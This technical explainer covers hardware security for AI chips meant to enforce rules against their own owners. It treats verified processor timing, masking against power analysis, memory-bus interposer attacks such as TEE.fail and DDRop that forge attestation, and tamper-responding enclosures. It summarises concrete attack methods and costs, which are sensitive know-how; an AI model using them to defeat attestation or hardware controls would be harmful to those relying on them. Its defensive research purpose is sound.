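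If the contract lets a processor leak memory addresses only for instructions the program really executes, the Spectre example above is safe, because its out-of-bounds reads are never part of the real execution. A processor that leaks them violates the contract, so its designer has to fix the problem. This seems the right division of work for a chip that accepts programs from outsiders, since the program supplier's proof wouldn't have to describe the branch predictor.

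Contracts about instruction timing can still understate what the hardware leaks. Modern processors adjust their clock speed according to how much power they use, so power use affects running time. In 2022, researchers used this effect, called Hertzbleed, to extract keys remotely from code that followed the constant-time rules.

### Processors with proofs about timing

Several small processors now have proofs of this kind. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) checked three that use the RISC-V instruction set. *VeriCHERI* (2024) found three security bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex, the processor that Ploix, Melham and others later compared with its official specification. One of the bugs could have allowed a timing attack like Meltdown, and no check of functional correctness would have caught it.

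Lau and colleagues went further with a four-stage processor that runs part of the RISC-V instruction set, predicts branches and handles interrupts. They proved that it computes correctly and that its cycle-by-cycle timing depends only on public data and on what the contract allows to leak. They proved the timing claim by showing that the processor always takes the same time as a "shadow" copy that receives the permitted leaks but never the secrets.

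The proof exposed a mistake in the contract, which was initially based on the usual constant-time rules. A program can also change the address the processor jumps to after an interrupt, and if a secret influences that address, it influences what the processor does next. The proof could be completed only after such changes were added to the list of permitted leaks.

Lau and colleagues also wrote an analysis that checks whether a compiled program obeys the contract, and proved the analysis sound. It took less than a second to confirm that an encryption program obeys the contract. The combined theorem covers that program on that processor, so users don't have to trust the compiler or the contract. They still have to trust a 200-line program that translates the circuit into Verilog, and the model of memory, since the proof does not cover caches. The proof also excludes power use, timing within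 a cycle and physical access. The processor runs a single thread, cannot modify its own instructions, and has not yet been tested as part of a complete chip.

Reineke points out that makers of commercial processors usually keep their designs closed, so outsiders can't analyse them. Lau and colleagues add that none of the proposed defences against speculative attacks that they discuss has a verified circuit. It is therefore hard to say how much a guarantee would slow down a fast processor. Athalye and colleagues' verified signing device is a poor guide, because it is slow mainly because of its compiler. A slow processor could guard an attestation key, but it couldn't do the GPU's work, so the GPU could still leak any secrets that its own programs handle.

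### Masking

Constant-time code does not stop power analysis, because the chip still uses slightly different amounts of energy for different data. Masking makes those differences less useful. The chip splits each secret bit x into n shares, so that

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ.

It chooses the first n − 1 shares at random, then sets the last one to make the equation true. With n = 3 and x = 1, the shares might be 0, 1 and 0 in one run and 1, 1 and 1 in the next.

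An attacker who learns any n − 1 shares learns nothing about x. Whatever the values of those shares, the missing share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one of these makes x = 0 while the other makes x = 1.

The chip has to compute without putting the shares together. XOR is easy, since the chip can XOR the first shares of two numbers, then the second shares, and so on. Multiplication is harder because the chip must multiply every share of one number by every share of the other. If each number has n shares, this takes n² small multiplications and extra random bits. In 2003 Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner showed how to do this securely in what they called the probing model. In this model, the attacker may read up to a fixed number of wires exactly, and a proof must show that those readings reveal nothing about the secret.

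A real attacker gets a noisy measurement of the whole chip instead of exact readings of a few wires. Suppose each measurement lets the attacker guess each share correctly with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε = 0 would be no better than tossing a coin. The attacker combines the n guesses with XOR. The result is right whenever an even number of guesses are wrong, and if the errors are independent this has probability

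(1 + εⁿ)/2.

The number of measurements needed to detect such a small advantage grows as 1/ε²ⁿ. For example, if ε = 0.1, each guess is right 55% of the time. A majority vote over about 4/ε²ⁿ measurements then gives the right bit with about 98% confidence. The last column of the table assumes that the chip uses the secret only when it starts, and restarts every 3.14 seconds, as the AMD servers did in Buhren and Krachenfels's attack.

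| Shares | Chance that one combined guess is right | Measurements for 98% confidence | Time at 1,000 a second | Time at one per restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 400 | 0.4 seconds | 21 minutes |
| 2 | 50.5% | 40,000 | 40 seconds | 35 hours |
| 3 | 50.05% | 4 million | 67 minutes | 145 days |
| 4 | 50.005% | 400 million | 4.6 days | 40 years |

The work needed to attack a masked implementation grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the computation needed for multiplication grows only with the square of that number. *New Instantiations of the CRYPTO 2017 Masking Schemes* (2018) reports this exponential growth as an experimental finding. In *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (2023), Béguinot, Liu and colleagues derive limits on the success of any side-channel attack, for any number of shares.

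The calculation also depends on the attacker's measurements being very noisy. If better equipment let the attacker guess each share correctly 95% of the time, then ε = 0.9, and even with four shares a single combined guess would be right 83% of the time. The shares must be truly random and new in every run, and the chip must not use the same share so often within a run that the attacker can average the noise away.

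### When the shares do not leak separately

Both the probing model and the calculation assume that each observation depends on only a few shares. Real circuits can violate this because signals arrive at slightly different times, and until they settle a wire may briefly carry an unintended value, called a glitch. Suppose a circuit multiplies two secret bits, x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and y = y₁ ⊕ y₂. With a new random bit r, the shares of the product are

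z₁ = x₁y₁ ⊕ r
z₂ = x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁ ⊕ x₂y₂ ⊕ r.

Once the circuit has settled, r makes each share equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if r arrives last, the wire for z₂ briefly carries the other three terms, which together equal xy ⊕ x₁y₁. Since x₁y₁ is 1 in a quarter of runs, this temporary value is 1 in a quarter of runs if xy = 0 and in three quarters if xy = 1. The wire therefore leaks information about the secret product, although the settled values still satisfy the theorem.

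In 2005 Stefan Mangard and others tested this on a purpose-built chip and showed that glitches exposed its masked encryption circuits to power analysis. Designers can add registers that hold signals back until they settle, though this makes the circuit somewhat slower and larger. They can also use a stricter version of the probing model, in which one probe reveals every signal that feeds into a wire. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), a preprint with machine-checked proofs about two-share masking, leaves the extension to this stricter model open.

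Coupling also breaks the assumption that each share leaks independently. Neighbouring wires affect each other electrically, and all the circuits on a supply line share its voltage, so the power one share uses can depend on another. Thomas De Cnudde and others measured such leaks in 2018 on programmable chips running correctly masked designs. Software can cause a similar leak by overwriting x₁ with x₂ in the same register. The power used then depends on whether the bit changes, which is x₁ ⊕ x₂, and this equals the secret when there are only two shares.

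Placing the shares farther apart reduces coupling, but proofs about a circuit's logic do not cover the distances between wires. A designer therefore has to manufacture the chip and measure it. These tests can show that the key was not revealed by a given number of recordings made with given equipment, which is weaker evidence that the chip is secure against an owner who can keep recording for years.

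## Attacks on the connection between processor and memory

Even a processor that masks its keys perfectly has to store most of its data in separate memory chips. The data travels over wires on the circuit board, where the machine's owner can attach equipment. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks on these wires that defeated secure enclaves with encrypted memory. Each attack used parts that cost $1,000 or less.

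### Why the data leaves the chip, and what it needs there

Fast memory inside a processor usually takes six transistors per bit. A large server may hold 1 TiB of data (2⁴⁰ bytes), and storing it all in such memory would take about 53 trillion transistors, about 250 times as many as Nvidia's B200 has. Processors therefore keep only recently used data in their caches. The rest goes into DRAM, a denser memory that factories make by a different process. In most servers, DRAM sits on modules that plug into slots on the circuit board. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive standards for the connection between the processor and this memory.

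*YAVIN* (2026) lists the dangers to data that takes this route: an attacker can probe the wires, tamper with the traffic, or read what lingers in the memory after the power goes off. An enclave needs three guarantees against them:

- **Confidentiality:** nobody who watches the wires can learn the data.
- **Integrity:** the processor notices if anyone has altered the data or moved it to another address.
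- **Freshness:** the processor receives the latest version written to that address.

Encryption is meant to keep data confidential. To protect the data's integrity, the processor can store with it a message authentication code (MAC), a short number computed from the data, its address and a secret key. An attacker who changes the data can't work out the matching MAC without the key. *TME-Box* (2024) explains that Intel's memory encryption can keep one MAC for each 64-byte line, the unit in which the processor reads memory. If the MAC doesn't match, the processor receives a fixed pattern or an error.

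A MAC does not provide freshness. Suppose a program stores 5 at some address and later replaces it with 9. An attacker who recorded the encrypted 5 and its MAC can put both back. The MAC is correct for that value at that address, so the check passes. *SecScale* (2024) describes this gap in the server version of Intel's SGX. Lie and colleagues had used a model checker to find the same kind of replay attack in XOM two decades earlier.

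Replay can make a program violate a property that was proven about it. The proof that the array program stays within bounds assumes that a read returns whatever the program last wrote. Suppose the processor keeps the array's length n in external memory, and n was 1,000 for an earlier array but is now 10. If an attacker restores the old value, the loop writes 990 cells past the end. The same attack could work on the proof checker. If the checker records "accept" for one program and then "reject" for the next at the same address, an attacker who cancels the second write leaves "accept" in place.

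### How encrypted memory reveals repeated values

Current server enclaves from Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption. If k is the key, a the address and x the data, the encrypted value is

c = E(k, a, x).

The same data encrypts differently at two addresses because the encryption depends on the address. But the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. If an address holds only "yes" or "no", an observer sees just two ciphertexts there. Once they learn which one means "yes", they can read every later answer without the key.

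Observing encrypted values in memory also defeats constant-time code. A typical signing program splits its secret key into groups of a few bits and uses each group to choose an entry from a table. To hide the choice, it reads every entry and copies the chosen one to a fixed working address. Neither the timing nor the addresses depend on the secret, but the encrypted value at the working address does. With 4-bit groups, only 16 encrypted values are possible, so an observer who has matched each one to its table entry can read a 256-bit key in 64 steps.

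The first version of SGX, for ordinary PCs, prevented this with a version number v that changed at every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the formula, with ⊕ again standing for XOR:

c = x ⊕ AES(k, a, v).

AES is a standard encryption function. For two writes of the same value to produce unrelated results, every 64-byte line needs a 64-bit version number, and the processor has to protect those numbers from replay too.

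### Four attacks in twelve months

Each attack requires control of the server's software and enough physical access to insert an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | What the interposer does | Enclaves affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects addresses | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | SGX |
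| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The Leuven researchers had helped to develop BadRAM, a 2024 attack on AMD's enclaves that, according to SecurityWeek, needed $10 of equipment. KU Leuven notes that Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to the researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory". Intel says that on SGX the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to protected memory.

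WireTap, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the traffic between processor and memory and does not alter it. The researchers matched encrypted values to known data and extracted a server's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Both attacks worked only on DDR4. Within weeks, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had done the same on DDR5, which newer servers use. Earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000, but they used second-hand parts, including old measuring instruments designed for other purposes. From an Intel server with fully updated software, they extracted the key that certifies its attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report.

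Chuang and colleagues went on to attack services that rely on such reports:

- They presented an attestation report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it were their own, then ran programs on a GPU with no protection at all while passing Nvidia's attestation.
- They took a secret key from one enclave in Secret, a blockchain network whose members all share one master key. This gave them the master key and access to every member's confidential data.
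- They recovered signing keys from constant-time code on AMD's Zen 5. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the same data still crosses the wires.

The Nvidia result is the most relevant to AI chips. Once an attacker has forged the main processor's attestation, a genuine GPU report can come from the wrong machine.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents an interposer that makes a memory module discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place and decrypts correctly, and nothing shows that it is out of date. Installing the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to change data on a current TDX system instead of only reading it. Fabricked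 had also made protective writes disappear on AMD processors, but it relied on a design error that AMD could patch.

On TDX, trusted firmware sets up the tables that decide which memory each virtual machine may use, and clears each new table by filling it with empty entries. When De Meulemeester and colleagues dropped those writes, the table kept data they had left there beforehand. Their own virtual machine could then reach any address in the server's memory. They used this in two ways:

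- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debugging mode, which let them copy its memory in readable form. Each try had a 50% chance of success, and afterwards they restored the original data so that the victim noticed nothing.
- They started a virtual machine containing a program of their choice and overwrote its measurement with that of an approved program. TDX then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

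Intel offers a stronger mode of TDX that adds MACs. It blocks the first use but not the second, in which the attackers alter data encrypted with their own virtual machine's key. The stronger mode therefore protects one customer from another, but it does not protect a regulator from an owner who starts a forbidden program and reports an approved one. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

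The cost would hardly deter an owner. If each server holds eight AI chips, 10,000 chips need 1,250 servers. The parts for one interposer per server would cost about $200,000 in total, which can be less than the price of a single server.

### The argument over physical access

Intel considers these attacks outside the scope of its memory encryption. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change that position. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would provide no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop.

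Intel had been open about this limit. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram et al., 2025), which Intel first published in March 2021, compares the PC and server versions of SGX. It states that the server version has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. The server version guarantees confidentiality only against an attacker who sees the encrypted memory once, not while the system is changing it, so the guarantee does not cover an interposer that keeps recording.

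De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They describe three ways an attacker could get the brief access needed: a technician or contractor may already work among the servers, someone could plant an interposer or a modified memory module during delivery, or a government could compel the operator to let it in. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) writes of physical access, "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

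Chuang and colleagues also note that processor makers expect server enclaves to run in data centres with a trustworthy operator, but some blockchain services let anyone join from anywhere if their machine produces a valid attestation report.

The makers' position is defensible for an ordinary cloud customer, because a large cloud company guards its buildings. It fails when the hardware must constrain its own owner, who can take time installing interposers, practise on spare servers and repeat failed attempts.

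The available remedies have the same limitation. They tell a customer who has the machine, which doesn't help a regulator who suspects the holder. Intel suggests that owners identify the platform certificates they hold, so that customers know who is responsible for a machine's physical protection, and *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel already supplies software for such endorsements. Chuang and colleagues report that blockchain services have begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only listed processors.

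An inspector who opens the server's case could find DDRop's interposer, because it has to be there while it works. But an attacker who uses TEE.fail to steal a key can remove the equipment afterwards and go on signing false reports. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with a microcode update, so Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

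### A tree of hashes

Processor designers have long known how to provide freshness. The simplest method would be to keep a hash of every line of memory on the chip, but the hashes would take up far too much room. A hash tree stores almost all of them in external memory and keeps only its small root on the chip.

The processor builds the tree from the bottom up. It computes a short keyed hash, in effect a MAC, of each 64-byte line and groups the hashes of eight neighbouring lines into a node. It then hashes that node, groups the result with the hashes of seven other nodes, and repeats this until only the root is left.

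To read a line, the processor hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the node above, then checks that node against the next one up, and so on to the root. To write a line, it updates every hash on the path. An attacker who restores an old line causes a mismatch in the node above, and restoring the old version of that node only moves the mismatch up one level. To eliminate the mismatch, they would have to change the root, which never leaves the chip. A dropped write also causes a mismatch, because the updated hashes don't match the old line still in memory.

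Lie and colleagues verified a slow repair to XOM that read the entire protected region at every check. With a tree, each check reads one node per level, but a large memory needs many levels. For example, 1 TiB is 2⁴⁰ bytes, or 2³⁴ 64-byte lines. With eight branches per node, 11 levels cover 8¹¹ = 2³³ lines, which is half the memory, so the tree needs 12.

If each hash takes 8 bytes, eight of them fill one 64-byte node. The first level then takes up an eighth as much space as the data, the second a sixty-fourth, and so on. Together, the levels take up a seventh as much space as the data, or about 146 GiB for 1 TiB. A processor can save time by keeping more than the root on the chip. For 1 TiB of data, the seventh level has 2¹³ nodes, which fit in 512 KiB. If that level is on the chip, a read needs at most six extra nodes from outside. Caching recently used nodes reduces that number further.

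The tree in the PC version of SGX protected at most 512 MB, as Chuang and colleagues note, but Intel wanted 1 TB for servers. Johnson and colleagues explain that each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight, so the increase would have taken four more levels. They considered the memory these levels would use onerous, and the extra traffic would have slowed programs down. Intel dropped the tree and its version numbers, leaving only a small delay for encryption. This made server enclaves practical but also allowed these four attacks.

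### What freshness costs, and cheaper ways to get it

*SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022) presents a design that ran within 1% of the speed of memory with encryption alone, and on average 18.8% faster than memory protected by a tree with 64 branches per node. The tree therefore seems to have slowed the processor by roughly a sixth on average, compared with encryption alone. In the worst case, a program ran nearly three times as fast with SecDDR as with the tree.

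A wider tree has fewer levels. With 64 branches per node, 1 TiB of memory needs 6 levels instead of 12, so the overhead that Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues measured is for a fairly favourable design.

SecDDR protects the wires instead of building a tree. The processor and the memory module each keep a counter that goes up with every transfer. The sender uses the counter to encrypt the MAC, so the same data and MAC never look the same twice on the wires. The module decrypts the MAC and stores it with the data. Only the processor checks the MAC, when it reads the data back. If an attacker replays an old transfer, the MAC decrypts to nonsense because it was encrypted with an old counter value.

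Four years before DDRop, Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues also foresaw that an attacker might stop a write from reaching its destination. To prevent this, they added an encrypted checksum that lets the memory detect a wrong address before it stores anything. If a write never arrives, the two counters should no longer match, so the next read fails its check.

Intel already uses a similar approach in two-processor servers, where the link between the processors has encryption, integrity and replay protection. This adds little overhead because both processors can keep a counter. Ordinary DRAM has no circuit for keeping one, so SecDDR requires memory makers to add it to some of the chips on every module. Those chips then become part of the trusted computing base.

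*Secure Scattered Memory* proposes storing data as secret shares, an idea related to masking. It reports that this protects against replay attacks and runs 10% slower than the encryption that Intel and AMD use now.

AI programs may need simpler replay protection than a general server does. A model that is only answering questions never changes its weights. If the chip chooses a new key each time it loads a model, each address holding weights has only one valid version under that key. An attacker has no older version to replay, so MACs alone would be enough. Training rewrites the weights constantly, but usually in large blocks, so a chip could keep one version number for each 1 MiB block instead of each 64-byte line. For 80 GB of memory, it would need about 76,000 numbers of 8 bytes each, or about 600 kilobytes, which fits on the chip without a tree. The saving depends on programs rewriting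 whole blocks, because a small change would force the chip to recompute every MAC in the block.

A safety policy could also require the supplier to prove that a program stays within its own memory even if every read from external memory returns an arbitrary value. This is realistic for matrix multiplication, where the addresses depend on the sizes of the matrices and not on their contents, provided the sizes and loop counters stay on the chip. The program's code would also have to stay on the chip or be checked whenever the chip fetches it. An attacker could still corrupt the results, but could not use replay to make the program access memory outside its bounds.

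### Keeping the memory inside the package

The interposers in all four attacks fit between a module and its slot, and a chip whose memory shares its package has no such slot. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues exclude attacks inside a package from their threat model because they are much harder. The attacker would have to unsolder the package, remove layers of material and connect to wires a few microns wide or less, all while keeping the chip running at full speed.

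Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have their memory and processor in one package. The H100 holds 80 GB this way, so none of these interposers could reach a model's weights stored there. But the processor that starts the GPU's programs and attests to them normally keeps its data in plug-in memory modules, and TEE.fail succeeded by attacking that processor. A proof gate would therefore be safer inside the GPU's package, with enough memory of its own to hold the program and the proof while it checks them.

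The size of that memory depends on the checker. The long test proof that Appel and colleagues used would roughly fill the H100's largest cache, though reading it in pieces from external memory would reduce the space needed. The checker could hash the pieces as they arrive. Any pieces an attacker substituted would still have to form a valid proof of the formula the chip had generated itself.

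## Packaging that shows, resists or responds to tampering

Keeping a proof checker and its memory inside the GPU's package puts them where an interposer can't reach them, but the package then has to withstand an owner with tools and plenty of time. Banks have used tamper-resistant hardware since the 1980s to protect the keys that secure customers' PINs. The best of these enclosures seem to be very hard to open. Attackers have had more success by finding something valuable outside the enclosure, or by exploiting commands whose effects the sealed computer's designers had not foreseen.

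### How a module erases its own secrets

A tamper-responding module stores its secrets in a small memory that loses its contents without power. A battery powers the memory when someone unplugs the device. A mesh of thin conductors surrounds the electronics, and a monitoring circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. Anyone who drills through the wall will probably cut a conductor or connect two of them, which changes the reading and causes the circuit to erase the memory. Other sensors detect light, radiation, unusual voltages and extreme temperatures.

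*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) distinguishes passive zeroisation, which disconnects the memory's power, from active zeroisation, which overwrites the data. Disconnecting the power may not be enough, because memory chips can hold data for a while without it. According to *Physical Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, some memory keeps its contents for several seconds below about −20 °C and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze a module, cut it open and read the memory before the data fades.

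Data that stays in the same part of memory for years also leaves a trace. In one bank security module that had used the same master keys for some years, about 90% of the relevant memory bits took on the keys' values when the module was switched on. If six bits of a 56-bit key are wrong, there are only about 32 million possible corrections, which a computer can try in seconds. Better modules therefore move their keys around in memory. They also erase the keys if the temperature falls too low.

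Designers can make zeroisation fast by encrypting all large data, so that the circuit only has to erase a short key. This is harder for a GPU, which normally holds a model's weights unencrypted in its working memory. Even at the H100's full memory speed of about 3 terabytes per second, overwriting 80 gigabytes would take about 27 milliseconds, and the GPU would have to keep running throughout.

### IBM's sealed coprocessors

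The first commercially successful modules, the IBM 3848 and the VISA security module, were small computers in strong metal boxes. Opening the lid cut the power to the key memory, so maintenance staff destroyed the keys whenever they changed the batteries. The bank's managers then had to reload the keys from components kept in separate safes, but in practice they often just handed the components to the engineer. According to Anderson, an engineer could also disable the tamper sensing while changing a battery, then take the keys on the next visit.

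IBM avoided this in the 4758, a coprocessor card for servers, by putting the batteries outside the sealed core, so nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. The core contains the processor, the key memory and the alarm circuits. Solid aluminium shielding surrounds it, and a filter on the power supply blocks signals that might reveal what the processor is doing. A plastic sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors surrounds the shielding. The conductors are set in a material that looks and behaves much like them, so an attacker who cuts into the sheet has trouble finding them, let alone connecting anything to them.

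This last feature was meant to fix a weakness in an earlier IBM design, which wound fine wire around the electronics and set it in epoxy. An attacker could slowly wear away the epoxy, expose the wire and bridge it before cutting through.

Anderson and his students made some effort to attack the 4758 between 2000 and 2005, and he reported that he did not know how to defeat its hardware. His speculative suggestions included drilling a hole 8 millimetres deep and 0.1 millimetres wide, thin enough to miss the conductors, and destroying the alarm circuit before it could react. The second idea applies to every tamper-responding design, because an attacker can try to disable the circuit that starts the erasure before it acts.

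### What the highest certification tests

The American government's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels. The table gives the main physical requirements for a hardware module.

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | An opaque coating or enclosure, with seals or other evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of secrets if someone opens a cover or door |
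| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases the secrets |

At Level 4, a testing laboratory checks whether the envelope detects attempts to reach the secrets by methods such as cutting, drilling, grinding or dissolving the material. It also checks that the module shuts down or erases its secrets before a temperature or voltage outside the normal range can weaken its security.

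The 4758 was the first commercial processor to reach Level 4, under the original version of the standard. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, but noted that the makers publish little about how the defences work. They think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

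A laboratory can confirm that a module meets the requirements and survives a set of tests, but certification doesn't measure how much money or time an attacker would need to break it. This is what a regulator most needs to know for a rule about AI chips. If opening one enclosure cost $1,000, an owner could remove the restrictions from 10,000 chips for $10 million, a small fraction of what the chips cost. At $100,000 each, the total would be $1 billion, and buying unrestricted chips on the black market would probably be cheaper.

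### Secrets that escaped from an intact enclosure

The best-known theft of keys from a 4758 left its enclosure untouched. The coprocessor came with IBM software that let a bank's computers send it commands, such as to create a key or encrypt a message. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge found a way to combine permitted commands so that the coprocessor revealed the keys it was supposed to protect.

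The module used triple DES, a cipher whose key had two 56-bit halves. If the halves are identical, the cipher is no stronger than ordinary DES, and an attacker can find the key by trying all 2⁵⁶ possibilities. Bond and Clayton could make the module create many such keys and encrypt the same test message under each, then search for all of the keys at once. With 2¹⁴ keys, the first match should come after about 2⁴² trials. Because the software did not tie the two halves of a key together, they could combine halves from two recovered keys into a full-strength key that they knew, then make the module export its other keys encrypted under it.

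The attack on the IBM 4758 required one bank employee's permissions, a ten-minute session to collect data, and a few days of searching on a $995 circuit board. IBM later changed the software. *Physical Tamper Resistance* notes that the 4758's operating system had been formally verified, which left the applications running on it as the main risk. A proof-checking chip will also accept commands, such as those to install a new policy or approve a debugging session. Its specification would have to rule out harmful combinations of these commands as well as faults in each one.

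Drimer and colleagues found a different gap in payment terminals, the devices in shops where customers enter a PIN. They bought two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Both had passed an evaluation by Visa. A terminal could pass if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000, or if inserting a bug to steal PINs would be detected, take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000.

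The Ingenico terminal had a switch that detected opening, a sensor mesh across a whole layer of its circuit board, and a second mesh around its processor. These measures protected the bank's keys fairly well. But the customer's PIN and card details travelled unencrypted along a wire between the card and the processor, and anyone could reach part of that connection by opening a compartment. Drimer and colleagues tapped it with a bent paperclip. They tapped the Dione terminal with a needle pushed through a small hole in the back. Neither attack set off an alarm, and with practice each took minutes. The researchers repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC.

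The sensors had mostly worked as intended, but they protected the wrong boundary. The incentives were also poor, because merchants bought the terminals from a list the banks had approved, while customers often suffered the losses. Drimer and colleagues argue that such incentives also weaken certification. An AI company buying an enclosure that will restrict its own work would have even less reason to prefer the strongest one, so the regulator would have to choose both the enclosure and the testing laboratory.

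### Reading the silicon

An attacker who gets past the enclosure can dissolve the chip's package, photograph its circuits layer by layer, and place fine needles on wires that carry secrets. A focused ion beam, a tool that chip makers use to find faults, can cut individual connections or add new ones. In 2010 the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky described how he had spent months using such tools to extract secrets from an Infineon security chip of a kind used in personal computers.

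Attackers no longer always need needles to read signals inside a chip. In 2017 Shahin Tajik and others attacked an encrypted programmable chip made in a 28 nm process. They shone an infrared laser through the back of the silicon and read decrypted data from the way the reflected light changed with the voltages inside. Their optical resolution was only about 1 micron, like that of Huang's camera, but this was enough because they were reading electrical signals and did not need to see each gate clearly. The chip needed no preparation, and they estimated that the analysis would take an attacker less than ten working days.

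The cost of an attack varies greatly. *Physical Tamper Resistance* mentions a firm that spent half a million dollars and failed to work out how a games console recognised approved memory modules. Somebody eventually succeeded, with a custom laboratory and a budget of more than a million dollars. But the secret worked for every console of that type, so the cost per device was very small.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that electron microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper. But modern chips have smaller features and more layers of wiring, which makes it harder to find the right place to attack.

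### Enclosures that generate the key

A battery-backed module loses its protection, or destroys itself, when the battery runs out. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by making the key depend on the enclosure. Manufacturing variation makes the capacitances between the conductors in the mesh differ slightly from one enclosure to the next. At start-up, a circuit measures these capacitances and derives the key that decrypts the firmware. If someone has cut through the mesh while the power was off, the circuit derives the wrong key and the firmware stays encrypted.

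The measurements also change a little with temperature and age, so the circuit has to correct small errors without correcting the damage from a drill. Suppose a hole destroys the measurements behind 20 bits of the key. An attacker who knows the rest has only about a million (2²⁰) possibilities to try. The enclosure must spread the key over its surface so finely that any hole big enough to be useful to an attacker destroys far more bits than anyone can guess.

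In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the circuit switches to active monitoring once it has the key, and deletes both the key and the decrypted data if the measurements change. Petrie and Aarne mention three limits of such enclosures:

- Generating a key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors that react in milliseconds.
- The key passes through ordinary wires and registers whenever the chip uses it, and an attacker may be able to read it there with a probe or a laser.
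- Encrypted firmware keeps a chip from working only while the firmware stays secret. If a rogue employee of the manufacturer leaks one readable copy, the owner could run it on every chip.

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and elsewhere have tried using radio waves to detect tampering. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives, and the signal between them depends on every reflecting surface in the case. In 2021 Paul Staat and others tested this by pushing needles into a server. Under ideal conditions, they detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it had gone in 16 millimetres. Moving fans and temperature changes make detection harder in a working server.

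This method protects a large volume without covering every surface in mesh, so it might suit a server full of AI chips. However, 16 millimetres is a long way in, so the vulnerable parts would have to sit well away from the walls. Petrie and Aarne add that the tests used only metal probes. A glass fibre or plastic tool would probably disturb the radio waves much less.

### An enclosure for AI chips

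*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which puts each AI chip, its memory and a separate guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sits in the path of the chip's data. It encrypts outgoing data and can sign statements about the chip's work or block work that breaks a rule. If someone breaches the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips and, optionally, permanently disables the AI chip.

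A proof checker could run on the guarantee processor. The enclosure also addresses the failure of the payment terminals, because it covers the whole path between the checker, the AI chip and its memory. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that existing protective techniques come mostly from smart cards and other low-power devices, and that nobody has tested them extensively on chips like those used for AI. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention takes detailed power measurements, so it tests a way of monitoring the chip, not the strength of an enclosure.

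Heat is the most obvious difficulty. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, and its cooler normally presses against the back of the silicon, the side through which a laser can read the chip. A security boundary between the chip and the cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no opening leads to the chip.

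The enclosure's size affects security and maintenance. An enclosure around one chip gives an attacker little surface to work on and limits the loss if it fails, but it has to fit that model of chip closely and takes longer to design. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to develop, but an attacker who gets through it once can reach every chip inside.

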